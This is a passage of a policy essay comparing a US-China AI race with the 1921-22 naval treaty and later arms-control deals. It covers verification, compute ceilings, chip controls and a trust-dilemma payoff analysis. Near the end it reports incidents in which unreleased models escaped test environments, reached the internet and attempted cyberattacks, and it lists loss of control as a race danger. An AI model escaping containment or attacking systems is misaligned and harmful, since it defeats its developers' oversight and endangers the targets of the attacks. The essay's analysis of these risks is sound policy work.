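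Spending could still fall sharply if investors lost confidence. That might slow the race faster than any treaty, because investors can withdraw money in weeks. But a crash might hit one country much harder than the other, and either government could fund the work itself if it thought the race important enough. Chile kept buying warships even after it failed to borrow in 1898. A secret government project would have no customers, so financial strain would affect it more as it affected the naval race in 1921.

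### Voters and AI executives

In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, 64 per cent of American adults said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. Finke thinks public support for limits is plausible in the United States and Britain, but notes there is little data from most other countries.

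Such opinions may not change many votes. In 1921 Americans were paying for the battleships through their taxes and wanted to pay less. Congress has passed nothing on AI comparable to Senator Borah's resolution, which led to the Washington conference. After the Republicans' losses in the November 2026 midterm elections, a consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) thought Trump could gain at home from a deal with Xi on farm exports, which would be easier to reach than one on AI.

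Some pressure to slow down also comes from AI companies. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) reports that by early October the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for slower development. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its competitors, so executives worried about safety have a reason to want governments to slow everyone. But in January the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had doubted that an international agreement was feasible, though both favoured a slower pace.

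China has no comparable elections, so public pressure would act mainly on the US government. That doesn't necessarily rule out a deal. In 1922, public opinion mattered less in Japan than in Britain or the United States, but Japan still signed the naval treaty because Kato had his own reasons for doing so.

### What a Hughes would have to offer

Hughes won over the conference in 1921 partly by naming the ships his own country would scrap. Neither government's account of the 2026 summits mentions an offer of this kind. One modelled on the Washington treaty might look like this:

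| Washington, 1921–22 | A counterpart for AI | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Scrap named, unfinished ships | Stop work on named data centres, or use them only to run existing systems | Private companies own most of them |
| Begin no capital ships for ten years | Train nothing larger than the largest system so far | Better algorithms would still make systems more capable |
| Base the ratio on existing strength | Fix each country's share of compute | China would remain behind while the treaty lasted |
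| Freeze bases in the western Pacific | Relax chip controls in return for monitoring | China could use the chips if it left the treaty |

The United States has more to give up, which would make an American offer more convincing. But Hughes could scrap ships because the government owned them. To make similar cuts in AI, an American president would need to compensate the AI companies or get new powers from Congress.

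Giving up AI training at a data centre would also be a weaker concession than scrapping a battleship. It would cost the owner less, because the same chips could still earn money running existing systems. And because the owner would keep the chips, it could start training again almost at once.

China has less to cancel, so a Chinese offer would need something else. China might admit inspectors to its largest data centres before the United States did the same, or stop its companies from publishing the weights of their most capable models. Stopping publication would address an American complaint, since Bessent says attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models. It would also be hard to reverse secretly, because publishing weights is a public act.

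The hardest part of a deal between the United States and China would probably be agreeing on the ratio between their limits. Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Japan accepted an inferior ratio in the 1922 naval treaty, and its resentment of that ratio helped destroy the treaty. A ceiling on the size of any single training run would avoid this problem, because it would be the same for both countries.

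### Taiwan and the chips

Chile and Argentina settled their border before they cut their fleets, and Hughes negotiated over the Pacific and the battleships together. The closest parallel today is the dispute over Taiwan, which China claims and the United States arms. Rider and Owsiak found that rivals have particular trouble settling disputes over land that would make its owner stronger. Taiwan is an extreme case because of its chip factories. Arbitration sometimes helps settle such disputes, but China regards Taiwan as an internal matter and is very unlikely to let a foreign judge decide it.

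A settlement would not necessarily end the AI race either. It would make war less likely and so reduce the demand for military AI, but both countries would still want the economic gains from AI. Countries can also agree to a narrow limit without a settlement, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they signed the ABM Treaty while backing opposite sides in the Vietnam War.

Chip controls are a more promising subject for negotiation. Beijing says they hold back its companies. Relaxing them would ease that grievance, but it would also let China build AI faster, which would worry Washington. A treaty could ease this conflict, because extra chips would be less alarming if inspectors could see how they were used.

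But the offer may be losing its value. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it can buy under licence, because it was trying to develop its own. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If so, Beijing may still want the better chips that Washington withholds, but they would become a less valuable concession as Chinese chips improve.

### Why a laggard might keep going

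Germany stopped trying to match the British fleet when it could not catch up and needed the money for its army. China has less reason to drop out of an AI race, because it is only months behind the leader and can learn from the leader's discoveries. China also wants AI for both its armed forces and its economy, whereas battleships were no use to the German army. China's current five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development".

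China could concentrate on using AI in factories and hospitals and leave superintelligence to the United States. It would be most likely to do this if its leaders thought superintelligence was impossible, distant or not very useful in war. If they thought it would let the United States disarm China, they would find conceding the race intolerable. So China's leaders would need nearly opposite beliefs to concede the race than to sign a treaty.

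### The case that the race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024) set out that second belief in *The Manhattan Trap*. For the sake of argument, they assume, as American advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. They then argue that a country would have to overcome three dangers to win.

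- **War.** An advantage is decisive only if it defeats a rival's nuclear deterrent. A rival that saw this coming might attack the data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Secrecy would be hard to maintain around such large buildings and so much electricity. If spies could steal the system, the leader would lose its lead, and if they couldn't, the rival would have more reason to attack.
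- **Loss of control.** To leave every rival behind, a system would probably have to improve extremely fast. Its developers would then have little time to test whether their methods of control still worked, and competition would give them less. A system that could defeat other countries' armies could also defeat their own.
- **Concentrated power.** The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. An American victory meant to protect democracy could therefore end it.

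Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is not a prisoners' dilemma but a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to. They give each country a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table has these last two figures the wrong way round, judging by the text.)

If p is the chance that the rival is holding back, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Restraint is better once p exceeds 1/9, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that even very imperfect verification could make a treaty work.

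The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. Suppose instead that winning safely is worth 20, twice as much as a treaty, and that any of the three dangers reduces the payoff to nothing. If the other payoffs stay the same, the confidence a government needs changes as follows:

| Chance of getting past each danger | Chance of getting past all three | Payoff from racing alone | Confidence needed that the rival is holding back |
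|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 2.5 | 12% |
| 60% | 22% | 4.3 | 15% |
| 70% | 34% | 6.9 | 24% |
| 75% | 42% | 8.4 | 39% |
| 80% | 51% | 10.2 | No level is enough |

At 70 per cent, fairly weak monitoring would be enough to make restraint worthwhile. At 80 per cent the game becomes a prisoners' dilemma, and restraint would not be worthwhile even for a side certain that its rival would hold back, unless cheating were penalised. Leaders who disagree only moderately about the dangers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a treaty.

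The best reply to the treaty's supporters is that a lasting lead may be worth more than any agreement. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) responds to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and prominent advocate of racing. It argues that he seems to assume China would not start a preventive war, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. Neither assumption looks safe, because China has nuclear weapons.

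Companies are trying to reach superintelligence by improving the same general-purpose systems they sell. This weakens Katzke and Futerman's prediction that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, and therefore easier to ban. A ban would have to stop those improvements at some point, but nobody knows at what point commercial progress becomes too dangerous.

### Evidence that would persuade both capitals

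McNamara put the case against missile defence to Kosygin in 1967, and their governments signed a treaty limiting it five years later. Both sides could calculate how many extra warheads would overwhelm a given number of interceptors. Nobody can calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence in the same way, and Katzke and Futerman deliberately take no position on how likely that is.

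Accidents may persuade officials more than theory does. Goldstein and Salib describe several incidents in which unreleased models at AI companies broke out of their test environments, got onto the internet and attempted cyberattacks. These incidents give American officials direct evidence that developers can lose control of a system, at least briefly. But Chinese officials might suspect that American warnings are meant to preserve the American lead, and American officials might suspect that Chinese warnings are meant to slow the United States down.

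An experiment that each country could repeat on its own systems would avoid much of this suspicion. The new dialogue might help. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expects the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. American and Soviet scientists held similar meetings before the ABM talks.

The argument about concentrated power might also persuade Chinese leaders more than its democratic wording suggests. Lonergan notes that China considers AI a risk to the Communist Party's security as well as to international security. Party leaders who worry about losing control of the army also have reason to worry about a small team controlling AI that is more powerful than the army.

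Evidence that AI is dangerous is often also evidence that it is powerful. An official who learns that a model can break into other companies' computers may decide to slow down, or may decide that his country must have the better model.

### What a new leader could change, and undo

In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". That assurance lasts only while both men are in power. A new American president takes office in January 2029, which is a long way off given how fast AI develops. Trump and Xi's trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

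An American president can change a good deal without Congress, including chip controls and the country's position in talks, but a successor could reverse those changes just as freely. A treaty would be harder to approve, since it needs two-thirds of the Senate, but not much harder to leave. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty with six months' notice. Officials below the president also matter. Treasury Secretary Bessent acknowledged differences with the Commerce Department over chip restrictions, then played them down in November.

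Trump partly fits Goldfien's pattern of a hawk who can make a deal without seeming weak, because he fought a trade war with China in 2025. Xi is harder to see as the dove on the other side. He wants human control of AI, but he has treated the Soviet collapse as a warning against weak leadership. Xi's successor might be more flexible or less, and the poor forecasts about Gorbachev in 1985 are a reason not to guess which.

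Policy can also change when a sitting leader changes his mind. Reagan was almost three years into his presidency when he began to take Soviet fear of the United States seriously. Trump could change his mind after a bad enough AI accident, though he might blame the company involved and do nothing to slow the race.

The risk of reversal is greatest if everything depends on the two men's friendship. Japan's navy is an example of this risk, because the treaty faction's policy did not outlast the faction's control of the important posts. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, said in an Associated Press report published by Fortune that the emphasis on working-level talks in September suggested an effort to make stability more durable.

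### Private builders and slow diplomats

Private companies are building AI, which is a real difference from 1921, and some critics doubt that governments can agree to limit it. Chip controls show that private development does not rule out such limits. The American government already tells private firms which chips they may sell to China, and in November it extended the limits to computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad. Restricting American companies at home would be harder, because they have lawyers and lobbyists there and voters use their products.

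A more serious objection is that AI may advance too quickly for negotiations to keep up. A compute limit that is strict when proposed could be nearly useless by the time it is signed. The Washington conference lasted twelve weeks, and the first strategic arms talks lasted two and a half years. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 3.5-fold a year, it would fall by about a quarter in twelve weeks and by about 96% in two and a half years.

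Finke proposes imposing the limits first and deciding later when to relax them. His agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the ceiling on compute. These conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

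None of the eight earlier agreements he surveys defines when its purpose would be achieved. They mostly specify how a dissatisfied member can leave. A definition matters more for AI, because a country may give up large benefits and will want to know when it can have them. But good conditions for ending the limits are hard to write. If the test were a period without AI accidents, somebody who wanted to prolong the limits could cause an accident. If experts had to declare AI safe, companies would have a strong reason to influence them.

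A fixed end date makes signing easier for a government that fears a permanent mistake, but developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last year preparing to speed up development once it ended. Finke would also let members withdraw early, but says he would drop that clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of catching up.

### Trade pressure and smaller steps

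Goldstein and Salib want the United States to threaten to restrict trade if China refuses a mutual slowdown. Harding similarly combined an offer with a threat in 1921, when he was ready to build warships if the other powers rejected Hughes's proposal. The threat was credible because American shipyards had already started on the ships.

Trade pressure is easier to retaliate against. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need, and in September 2026 the two governments were still discussing how to restore supplies. Pressure could also strengthen Chinese officials who think safety is an excuse for holding their country back. It would probably work best if the United States also made an offer that did not keep China in second place, and showed that it was ready to slow its own companies.

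*How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, 2026) argues that neither country is ready to slow down but that they have plenty to discuss. This fairly describes the official talks. Small steps can lead to larger ones, as when the Soviet Union accepted inspections of troop exercises a year before it accepted them at missile plants. They can also take the place of larger ones, as when countries banned atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963 instead of banning all nuclear tests.

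What each government reports through the incident channel offers an early way to tell which is happening. A government that reported only its rival's accidents, or only those already in the newspapers, would reveal no hidden weakness of its own. If Washington promptly told Beijing that an unreleased American model had escaped, or Beijing did the same about a Chinese one, it would be admitting a weakness it could have hidden. Either government could send this small costly signal without slowing its AI development.
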